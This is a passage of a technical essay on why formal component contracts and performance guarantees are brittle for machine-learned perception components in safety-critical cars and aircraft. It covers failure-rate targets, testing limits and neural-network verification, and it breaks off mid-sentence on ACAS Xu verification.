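# Why contracts with formal performance guarantees can be brittle for machine-learning components in safety-critical functions

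## What a component contract is and how it can fail

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as a car's brakes or an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers usually build these systems from separate components. A carmaker, for example, may buy brakes from one supplier, a camera from another and control software from a third, and must then show that the assembled car is safe. Component contracts are one way to organise that work. A contract consists of an assumption about a component's environment and a guarantee about how the component behaves when that assumption holds. If every component satisfies its contract and the contracts fit together, engineers can conclude that the car is safe without analysing all of it at once.

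Engineers developed contracts for components designed by hand. They now also build in learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most of these are neural networks, which may, for example, detect pedestrians in camera images or choose a steering angle. Critics argue that contracts for such components are brittle, meaning that a guarantee gives full assurance while its assumptions hold but none once they are even slightly violated. They also argue that the accuracy needed for safety is hard to reach and harder to demonstrate. Judging this argument requires knowing fairly precisely what a contract requires of a component and what it leaves open.

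### Where contracts come from

The idea began in software. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, likened a program routine to a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 m, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it across the city within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes nothing. Meyer built on the logic that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the late 1960s, which describes code by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. That approach suits programs that run from start to finish. In the 2000s, researchers extended contracts to components such as brakes and cameras, which operate continuously and alongside one another. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) set out one such theory for SPEEDS, a European project on methods for teams designing different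 aspects of one system at the same time. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) brought the various theories into a single framework.

Contracts were attractive partly because they supported proof and partly because they required someone to write assumptions down. A designer working on one part of a system always makes assumptions about the other parts. Benveniste and colleagues trace much of the rework between manufacturers and suppliers to unwritten assumptions about how often a neighbouring part fails, what else draws on a shared resource, and where the limits of use lie. Writing these down helps even if the contract's guarantees are imperfect.

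### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In this example, a car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The figures below are illustrative round numbers. Three components have to work together, and only one of them, the detector, is learned.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector (a neural network reading camera images) | Daylight and a clear view of the road | Reports every pedestrian within 30 m, with a position error of at most 2 m |
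| Controller | Reported positions are wrong by at most 2 m | Full braking starts within 0.5 s of a report at 30 m or less |
| Brakes | Dry road | Full braking slows the car by at least 7 m/s² |

To stop, the car needs a distance of v·t + v²/2a, where t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. It travels 13.9 × 0.5 ≈ 7 m during the reaction time and 13.9² / 14 ≈ 14 m while braking, about 21 m in all. The controller acts when the reported distance falls to 30 m. Because of the position error, the pedestrian may then be only 28 m away, which leaves 7 m to spare. The car as a whole therefore has a contract too, which guarantees that it stops in time on a dry road, in daylight, at no more than 50 km/h, if the pedestrian is standing still and in view from 30 m or more.

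The three components form a single channel. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a study of an emergency braking system with a learned component, treats this arrangement as the weakest because the failure of any component compromises the whole channel.

### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines contracts using sets. A behaviour is one possible course of events, and a property is a set of behaviours. For example, "the road is dry" is the set of all courses of events in which the road is dry. A contract is a pair of properties, C = (A, G). An environment of the contract is anything whose behaviours all lie in A. A component M implements the contract if running M with any such environment produces only behaviours in G. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee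 Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) expresses the same requirement as an implication, A ⇒ G, that the component must satisfy, and compares a contract to the datasheet that comes with a part.

Many pairs describe the same contract, because what G contains outside A makes no difference. Incer and colleagues therefore replace G with G ∪ ¬A, the set of all behaviours that either meet the guarantee or violate the assumption. This canonical form leaves the environments and implementations unchanged and makes the formulas for refinement and composition short.

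Refinement determines when one component can replace another. In canonical form, C refines C′, written C ≤ C′, when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′, meaning that the new contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. A detector that works by day and by night and finds pedestrians out to 40 m, with the same position error, can replace the one in the table without a new stopping calculation. Brakes that guarantee 3.5 m/s² on both wet and dry roads cannot replace the brakes in the table, because their guarantee is weaker, even though it covers more road conditions.

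Composition yields the contract of two components working together:

C₁ ‖ C₂ = ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂ )

The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption is that the outside world is such that, if both components meet their guarantees, both of their assumptions hold. One component's guarantee can therefore satisfy another's assumption. For example, the controller needs positions that are wrong by at most 2 m, and the detector guarantees this in daylight with a clear view, so the outside world no longer has to meet that requirement. A dry road remains an assumption about the outside world because no component in the car can guarantee it.

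Software can now do some of the work of combining contracts. Narter and colleagues compute the contract of a braking system from separate contracts for a safety supervisor, the vehicle's response and a predictor of the remaining clearance. In their example, the measured distance to the obstacle is an input, and no component's contract guarantees its accuracy. That simplification is reasonable in a paper about algorithms, but it leaves out the part of the system where a learned detector would be used.

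### The wet road

Suppose it has just stopped raining. The light is good and the view is clear, but the road is wet, so full braking now gives only 3.5 m/s². The braking distance doubles to nearly 28 m, and the car needs about 35 m to stop. It hits the pedestrian, at about 24 km/h in the worst case.

No component has broken its contract. The detector reported the pedestrian in time and to within 2 m, and the controller applied full braking within half a second. The brakes guaranteed 7 m/s² on a dry road, but the road was wet. In the canonical form, every wet-road behaviour lies in ¬A, so the contract permits all of them, including collisions. An implication with a false premise is true, so whenever A is false, a component satisfies its contract trivially, whatever it does. At the extreme, every component implements a contract whose assumption can never hold. Benveniste and colleagues guard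 against that case by calling a contract compatible only if some environment can meet its assumption. Compatibility shows that a suitable road exists, but not that the car is driving on one.

For Meyer, a failed assumption in software always reveals a bug in the calling program, so a programmer can find the faulty call and correct it. When bad weather breaks an assumption made for a car, there is no faulty call to correct, and the responsibility moves to whoever let the car drive at that speed on that road.

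A defender of contracts can fairly say that the method worked here, because the "dry road" condition in the brakes' contract also appeared in the contract for the whole car, where any engineer could read it. If a second brake contract guarantees a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² on wet roads, the same calculation shows that the car must slow to about 44 km/h to stop within 28 m. When somebody has foreseen a condition and can measure it, this is a good way to find the problem before the car hits a pedestrian.

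The example also shows that a contract is brittle when its guarantee ends abruptly even though safety declines gradually. With 28 m available, the car needs a deceleration of about 4.6 m/s². On a damp road that gives 5 m/s², it still stops in time, after about 26 m. But the guarantee no longer applies, because the contract covers only dry roads, and nobody could tell from the contract alone that the damp road is harmless and the wet one dangerous. For brakes, engineers can make the guarantee less abrupt by using a formula from physics to state the stopping distance as a function of the deceleration. No such formula exists for a neural network that detects pedestrians, and much of the dispute is about whether anything can replace it.

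### From a model to the real street

The wet road is one case of a more general rule. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey that drew 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers, separate guarantees about models from guarantees about the world. A model-level guarantee Ĝ (they call it abstract) is a property of a mathematical model m and of the data x that went into the design. Engineers can establish it at a desk. An operational guarantee G is a property of a real system w in its real environment e. An assumption A connects them, and it may concern all four at once:

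(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and its data have the property, and the assumption holds for this model, data, system and environment, then the real system also has the property.

In the braking example, m is the stopping formula with a = 7 m/s², and x might be a file of brake tests on dry asphalt. Both remain correct in the rain, but the inference from them to the street fails. Checking the formula more rigorously would not have helped, because a stronger proof makes Ĝ more certain but not A. When A is false, G may still be true, as it is on the damp road, but the analysis gives no reason to believe it.

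Li and colleagues require that an assumption be possible to satisfy and possible to refute. This excludes statements like "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. Their example of a proper assumption is the absence of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. A claim such as "the detector misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand" usually rests on a set of test images. It carries over to the street only if the detector receives the same kinds of images there, in the same proportions. Engineers can test for violations of this assumption, so it meets the requirement, but distribution shift is much harder to observe than a condition such as a wet road.

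### What changes when a component is learned

For most vehicles, the natural place to look for assumptions is the operational design domain, the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions that engineers design the system for. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the example of a driver assistance system for freeways, by day, in good weather. For brakes, such a description is almost the whole assumption, because physics determines how they perform if the road is dry and the parts are sound.

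Designers of an ordinary component write down what it should do, but for a learned component such as a detector, the National Academies committee observes, the training examples are the specification. They cannot cover every possible image, so the specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the hope that the network's response to an image between two training examples will lie between the two correct responses, which does not always happen. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background. A contract for that system that assumed "daylight, clear view" would have looked sensible but been wrong, because nobody had thought of the condition that mattered, the presence of snow.

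Under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who meets every listed condition is entitled to the result. The supplier of a learned component can't list every condition because it doesn't know them all. The detector's guarantee assumes something like "the scene resembles the training and test images in every respect that affects the network", and no one can list those respects. Specifying the operational design domain doesn't solve the problem, because roads are what the National Academies report calls an open world, where new kinds of vehicles and objects turn up even inside the domain. For example, a pedestrian carrying a mattress on a sunny day is within the braking car's domain but may be unlike anything the detector has learned to recognise.

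*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that engineers turn to machine learning precisely where they cannot program a function by hand. They often cannot program it because they cannot specify it, and the paper gives the missing specification as one reason firm error bounds are unlikely. It proposes combining statistical guarantees with symbolic analysis of the trained model.

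Contracts for learned components are also new, which limits the evidence for or against their brittleness. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) examined 288 papers gathered in July 2023. Only 23 dealt with uncertain or random behaviour, and only two proposed contracts for learned components. More recently, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls for machine-checkable contracts that cover machine learning, and *CUBICS* (2026) gives each learned component a separate contract for each operating situation, defined by factors like rain, wind and time of day. The brittleness argument is therefore mostly a prediction from what is known about contracts and neural networks, rather than a conclusion from a long record of contracts that failed in service.

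### The argument in two claims

The argument contains two claims, which need different evidence.

A contract can fail when the system meets an unexpected situation. The guarantee applies only where its assumption holds, and a system that works in the open world will sooner or later meet conditions where it doesn't. With a learned component, nobody can fully specify the conditions that satisfy the assumption or reliably tell during operation whether the system is still within them, so the guarantee can lapse without anyone noticing. The National Academies committee comes close to this position in finding that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions engineers cannot check before deployment.

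The other claim is about accuracy, and it can fail even when every assumption holds. Emergency braking needs a detector that almost never misses a pedestrian. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, an article on the committee's work, committee chair George Pappas contrasts the 95 or 97 percent accuracy that may satisfy people in machine learning with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that engineers want in safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because accuracy on test examples and failure in operation are different quantities, but a gap of seven orders of magnitude is large even for a loose comparison. If a component did reach the lower error rate, engineers would still need evidence that it had.

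Either claim could be true without the other. A sorting robot in a closed warehouse with fixed lighting may never encounter a surprise and still make too many mistakes. Engineers can make surprises rarer by widening the assumption to include night, rain and people with mattresses, but the detector then has to be accurate over a much harder set of scenes. The brake example involved the same trade-off, since including wet roads cut the guarantee from 7 to 3.5 m/s².

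Much of the claim about unexpected situations applies to any engineered system, not only to those that use machine learning. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate studied ordinary software, using a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles as their example. They argue that neither formal analysis nor careful listing can be relied on to reveal all the assumptions behind a component, and they note that unrecorded assumptions have already caused accidents. Developers therefore cannot conclude that a system is safe merely because the stated assumptions hold. Danger also depends on the whole system. A program that estimates the fuel level cannot cause physical harm by itself, but a wrong estimate can lead a driver to run out of fuel, and a heavy vehicle is hard to control without engine power. Madni, Erwin and Sievers made a similar criticism in 2020, which is reported in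 *Resilience Modeling*, an entry in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK. They observed that traditional formal methods suit systems that behave predictably, which many modern systems do not. Trivial satisfaction is also a feature of the logic, so it can affect a contract for any component.

The usual way of repairing a contract is not available for learned components. When an unstated assumption about brakes comes to light, an engineer can write it down, measure it and recalculate. With a perception network, it is unclear even how to write down, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. A check that the vehicle is still inside its design domain may itself depend on a learned component that makes errors. Methods for proving properties of networks exist, but according to the National Academies committee, they only work on networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception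 models.

The claim about accuracy is also only partly specific to machine learning. Very small failure probabilities are hard to demonstrate by testing for any component, but the high starting error rate is specific to learned ones. The National Academies committee attributes it partly to the limits of sensing, as when a parked van hides a child, and partly to the statistical nature of training, which tends to lower the average error by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. For a pedestrian detector, the rare cases include many of the situations where the car most needs to brake.

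## The error rates that safety requires and what testing can show

How accurate a learned component has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Safety engineers decide how often the whole aircraft or car may suffer a given kind of accident, then divide that allowance among its systems and their components. The resulting error rate allowed for a neural network can be far more lenient than the 10⁻⁹ that critics of machine learning often quote, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to defend. No feasible amount of testing can confirm a rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

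### The targets in force

Civil aviation has the most explicit targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular in which the US aviation regulator explains how makers of large aeroplanes can comply with its rules, grades failures by their consequences. A minor failure, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur about once in a thousand flight hours (10⁻³). The limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure and 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, which may kill a small number of people. The limit is 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft. The regulator does not expect a failure with that rate to happen even once in the working life of all aircraft of the type.

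The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share. So 10⁻⁹ is a limit on the rate of one kind of failure of a whole aircraft, and was not meant as an accuracy score for a component. The FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on the number alone. It requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it gives little weight to a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

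The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure when the function is needed. According to a data sheet from Pepperl+Fuchs, an equipment maker, that limit tightens from 1 in 10 at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. For a function that runs continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The automotive standard ISO 26262 has its own levels, A to D. At level D, random hardware faults must cause fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours.

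These industrial and automotive numbers don't cover the failures that matter most for a learned component. The software company itemis explains in its glossary that the figures in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware faults, because nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a mistake in a specification or a program. If a detector misses a pedestrian because its training images contained nobody similar, the hardware has not failed. A newer car standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that this standard requires numerical acceptance criteria for each safety goal. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles use broader language, requiring manufacturers to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risks to occupants and other road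 users. Somebody has to turn that phrase into a number before it can constrain a neural network.

### From the aircraft to a single image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, goes through this translation for an aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the pilots when they approach a restricted area. Pai takes the system and its failure budgets from an earlier safety assessment and derives a requirement for the network.

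| Level | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning function | Fails at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour | The failure is minor, because the pilots are also looking out for signs |
| Missed signs | At most 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | Missed signs are one of several possible causes of failure |
| Learned component | At most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation | An average flight passes two signs |
| Confirmation rule | At least 6 detections in 12 images | Twelve images fit into the time available for a warning |
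| Neural network | Misses at most 10% of images that show a sign | Follows from the two rows above |

The last step uses the binomial distribution. The component fails to confirm a sign when the network misses it in at least seven of the twelve images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(sign missed) = Σₖ₌₇¹² C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

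where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. This probability reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

In Pai's example, a network that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough, at least on paper. The National Academies committee concludes that statistical learning alone can't realistically close the gap between typical accuracy scores and 10⁻⁹, but this example has no such gap. How errors per image relate to the failure rate of a critical subsystem depends on the severity of the failure, the other safeguards and the number of images the system receives.

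Much of the leniency, however, comes from treating the twelve images as independent. Successive pictures of the same sign look much alike, and a trained network that no longer changes always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai concedes that the images are not independent. The defence is that the formula only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify on real image sequences, where errors cluster. This defence works for the requirement on the whole component but not for the requirement on single images. Suppose one sign in a thousand is so faded that the network misses it in all twelve images. This adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate per image, so the network may still pass at 10 percent. Yet the faded signs alone make the component fail on one sign in a thousand, five times more often than the target allows.

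Applying the formula to a stricter target shows how heavily it relies on the assumption that errors are independent. If a missed sign were catastrophic, and all the budgets shrank in proportion, the component could fail only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per taxi operation. The formula would then allow a miss rate of about 1.6 percent per image. Nobody should believe that a network with 98.4 percent accuracy, looking at the same sign twelve times, is reliable enough to be the only protection against a catastrophic failure.

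The allowable error rate also depends on the choice of formula. The earlier assessment used the Poisson distribution and allowed the network to miss 19 percent of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign. Under the binomial formula, that combination has a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. Pai also leaves false alarms out of the analysis and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

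### Images, pedestrians and hours

The same conversion for a road car needs one more ingredient, which is how often the car depends on the detector. Roughly,

deaths per hour = r × q × s

where r is the number of times per hour that the car must brake for a pedestrian, q is the probability that the detector misses that pedestrian, and s is the probability that a miss is fatal. Suppose society accepts one such death in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷), the car must brake for a pedestrian once in ten hours, and one miss in ten is fatal. Then q can be at most 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵, or one missed pedestrian in 100,000. A taxi in a crowded city centre that brakes for pedestrians ten times an hour would need a detector a hundred times better to meet the same hourly target.

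In the earlier example of a car driving at 50 km/h, the detector was guaranteed to report pedestrians within 30 m, and the car had 7 m to spare, which it covers in half a second. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes five in that time. Suppose one detection is enough to trigger braking. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the pedestrian in all five images with probability p⁵, where p is the miss rate per image, and a miss rate of up to 10 percent meets the hourly target. If the detector misses all five images whenever it misses one, the miss rate can be at most 0.001 percent to meet the same target. Real detectors are somewhere in between, and a score computed on separate photographs does not measure how strongly their errors cluster.

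A car that brakes after a single detection will also brake for false alarms. The camera takes 36,000 pictures an hour, so if the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there in one picture out of 10,000, the car brakes hard unnecessarily three or four times an hour. Requiring three detections out of five would reduce that to about once in 3 million hours, again assuming independence. But with a miss rate of 10 percent per picture, the car would then miss nearly 1 percent of pedestrians instead of 0.001 percent. A requirement that limits only misses, or only false alarms, is of little use because a developer can easily meet it by allowing more of the other error.

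### Why the requirement is hard to write

Engineers also have to define what counts as a miss. Burton gives the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road. Before testing it, engineers must decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance the detector must find one, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden behind other objects, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. A learned component's training examples serve as its specification, but they only partly answer these questions.

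Burton writes the contract for a learned function as a condition on every input i:

∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs and M(i) is the system's output for input i. The formula requires guarantee G to hold whenever assumption A does. Nobody can check this for every image a camera might record, and a real detector would fail on some of them anyway. Burton therefore uses a weaker condition, P(G | A) ≥ AC. The guarantee must hold for at least a share AC, the acceptance criterion, of the inputs that satisfy the assumption, weighted by how often they occur in use.

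Those weights are hard to set because nobody knows exactly how often a car will meet each kind of scene. Engineers can measure the share of test inputs on which the system fails, but this gives every input equal weight. If one test image in a hundred shows fog but the car drives in fog a tenth of the time, the measured rate will be wrong even though every count is correct. Burton concludes that engineers must infer whether the condition is met from several kinds of evidence, including direct measurement, studies of the model's weaknesses, and studies of how well later processing catches its errors. Burton expects that for many applications the argument will succeed only if the manufacturer narrows the situations in which the system operates.

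The scores that researchers usually publish are a poor substitute for the error rates that safety requires. The common score for detectors is average precision. Researchers vary how confident the detector must be before it reports an object, plot the share of reports that are correct against the share of objects found, and measure the area under the curve. This combines misses and false alarms in one number and includes confidence settings that the car will never use. A pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as one 10 m ahead in the lane. Because each image is treated separately, five misses in a row lower the score no more than five misses spread over a day's driving.

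Even the plain miss rate can be misleading when it is an average. Suppose Pai's sign detector misses 5 percent of images in clear weather and 50 percent in heavy rain, and it rains heavily a tenth of the time. The average miss rate is 9.5 percent, which meets the 10 percent requirement. But in heavy rain, the binomial formula gives a 39 percent chance of missing a sign altogether. Over all weather, the detector would miss nearly 4 percent of signs, almost 200 times the target.

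This pattern is likely in practice, since learned detectors tend to do worst in rare conditions. The National Academies committee therefore wants engineers to verify a component's accuracy across its whole operating domain. They would divide the domain into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. Aviation has a similar convention for weather. When designers calculate failure probabilities for an aircraft built to fly in cloud, the FAA normally expects them to assume it is flying in cloud, so they can't lower the estimated risk by averaging in clear weather. For a car detector, the equivalent would be a target it has to meet in the rain. The drawback of separate targets is that every scenario needs its own test evidence.

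### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If testers have seen no failures in n hours, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate at which such a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure.

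| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the last programme in the table would have to run for 4.7 billion hours instead.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about conventional software and examined two ways around it. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but this also needed excessive testing. The other was to run several separately written versions of a program and rely on them to fail independently, which experiments can't establish at these failure rates any more than they can establish the rates themselves.

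In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

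Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the fatality rate for human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This is a much looser target than aviation's, and a company with enough cars could drive enough miles to test against it. Ten thousand taxis that each drove 30,000 miles would cover 300 million miles in a year. But they would be driving on public roads, so the company would have the evidence only after the public had taken the risk.

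The same rule applies when n is the number of trials. To confirm Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, engineers would need about 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a miss, a large but feasible amount of recording. Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the network's average error to within 1.2 percentage points. But twelve pictures of one sign are not independent of each other, so the relevant count is the number of different signs and conditions in the data.

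Tests can't statistically confirm compliance with a rule that allows no failures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for cars that park themselves, and requires these cars to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in their path. The tests include placing an object at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. Even 300 perfect runs would only show that the car fails less than about once in a hundred such runs. The cars' low top speed of 30 km/h probably does more than the tests to make the rule reasonable.

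All these calculations are optimistic because they assume that test conditions match those in service, that somebody notices every failure, and that the system doesn't change. The last assumption is particularly hard to meet for learned components. The National Academies committee sensibly wants developers to collect unfamiliar cases after deployment and retrain the system on them, but retraining produces a different network. Unless developers can show that the new network is no worse than the old one in any way that matters, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero.

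### Replies to the testing argument

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with what they know about how a system was built and how similar systems have performed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that a feasible test can leave engineers confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if they were almost that confident before it began. If they instead start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t failure-free hours the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 100,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 100,000.

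Prior evidence can still greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose reviews and proofs have made engineers 90 percent sure that a program contains no fault that could cause the failure. After n hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is at most about 0.04/n per hour, however often a faulty version would fail. Reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes about 40 million hours, whereas engineers who started with no opinion would need a billion. Being 90 percent sure that there is no such fault may be reasonable for a small, carefully written program, but not for a pedestrian detector, which everyone knows makes mistakes. Its developers would have to rely on weaker prior evidence, such as simulations or the record of an earlier version, and then argue that this evidence resembles real driving.

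A more practical reply is to require less accuracy from the learned component. The National Academies committee notes that choosing its accuracy target involves weighing the cost of more training data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. Pai's detector can miss 10 percent of images mainly because pilots are looking for the same signs and because it gets twelve attempts. This looser target makes testing feasible, though still expensive, but it depends on the pilots continuing to look. Pai left the system's automatic braking out of the analysis, and a version that braked by itself might need a stricter limit. Any other backup justifies a looser target only if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the detector.

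Finally, conventional software never had to meet the standard that learned components fail, which is to show by testing that failures are rare enough. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and relies instead on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process has to be more rigorous when a failure would have more severe consequences. Aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities, as Pai points out, so nobody has shown by testing that flight-control code fails less than once in a billion hours. This approach has a good record. According to figures the National Academies committee cites, a person in 2022 could have taken a jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

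It would therefore be unfair to reject a learned component just because nobody has tested it for 3 billion hours. But conventional software can go without such testing because its developers start from written requirements, trace them into the design and code, and check them at each stage. The committee finds that established safeguards against software faults are generally incompatible with components that don't start from a specification. European aviation regulators have proposed linking numerical safety targets to the measured performance of learned models, which they never asked of ordinary software. The different treatment makes sense for a detector whose requirements exist mostly as a collection of images, because measured performance is a large part of the available evidence.

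## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Testing shows how a network behaves only on the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover every input in a set, even one far too large to test. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. If each value may rise or fall by up to 2 levels, up to 5³⁰⁷² different pictures are possible, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Programs called verifiers can sometimes prove within seconds that a network gives all of them the same label.

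Verifiers have improved a great deal, but what they can prove about image networks is still far weaker than a guarantee that a detector never misses a pedestrian. If engineers could prove that, they would not need billions of hours of testing.

### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network with its trained weights, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs must have. The input set is the assumption of a small contract, and the property is its guarantee. The verifier confirms that the property holds for the whole set, returns a counterexample (an input in the set whose output violates the property), or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

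*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it confirms is true, and complete if it confirms everything that is true. Safety depends on soundness. An incomplete verifier leaves some true properties unproved, which wastes effort but doesn't lead anyone to rely on a false one.

For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. Engineers start with a picture x* that the network gives the label y, and allow each pixel value to change by at most ε:

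D = { x : |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

The network computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. It is locally robust at x* if

score of y at x − score of j at x > 0, for every x in D and every other label j

In other words, no picture in D gets a different label from x*.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Suppose a network looks at only two pixels, and let a and b be the changes in their brightness, each between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

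h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b)

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ is the score for "pedestrian" minus the score for "background". For the original picture, where a = b = 0, m is 2.5. The network is robust if m stays above zero for every allowed a and b.

The simplest way to check this is to pass ranges through the network. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, and m is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The calculation allows both neurons to reach 2 at once, although h₁ = 2 requires b = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires b = −1.

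Straight lines keep track of such connections. Between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Therefore

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3

The b cancels, and the bound on m improves to −0.5. That is still not enough, so the verifier branches, meaning it considers separately the cases where a neuron is zero and where it is positive.

| Case | h₁ + h₂ | Smallest lead m |
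|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b (second neuron is zero) | at most 2 | 0.5 |
| a > b and a + b ≤ 0 (first neuron is zero) | a − b, at most 2 | 0.5 |
| a > b and a + b > 0 (both are positive) | 2a, at most 2 | 0.5 |

The lead is at least 0.5 in every case, which proves that the network is robust. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the lead would fall to −0.5 when both pixels brighten by 1, and a verifier could return that picture as a counterexample.

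Each branching step can double the number of cases, so a verifier for a large network needs bounds tight enough to settle most cases early. The general verification problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

### From collision avoidance to photographs

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took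 between seconds and days, and that some never finished.
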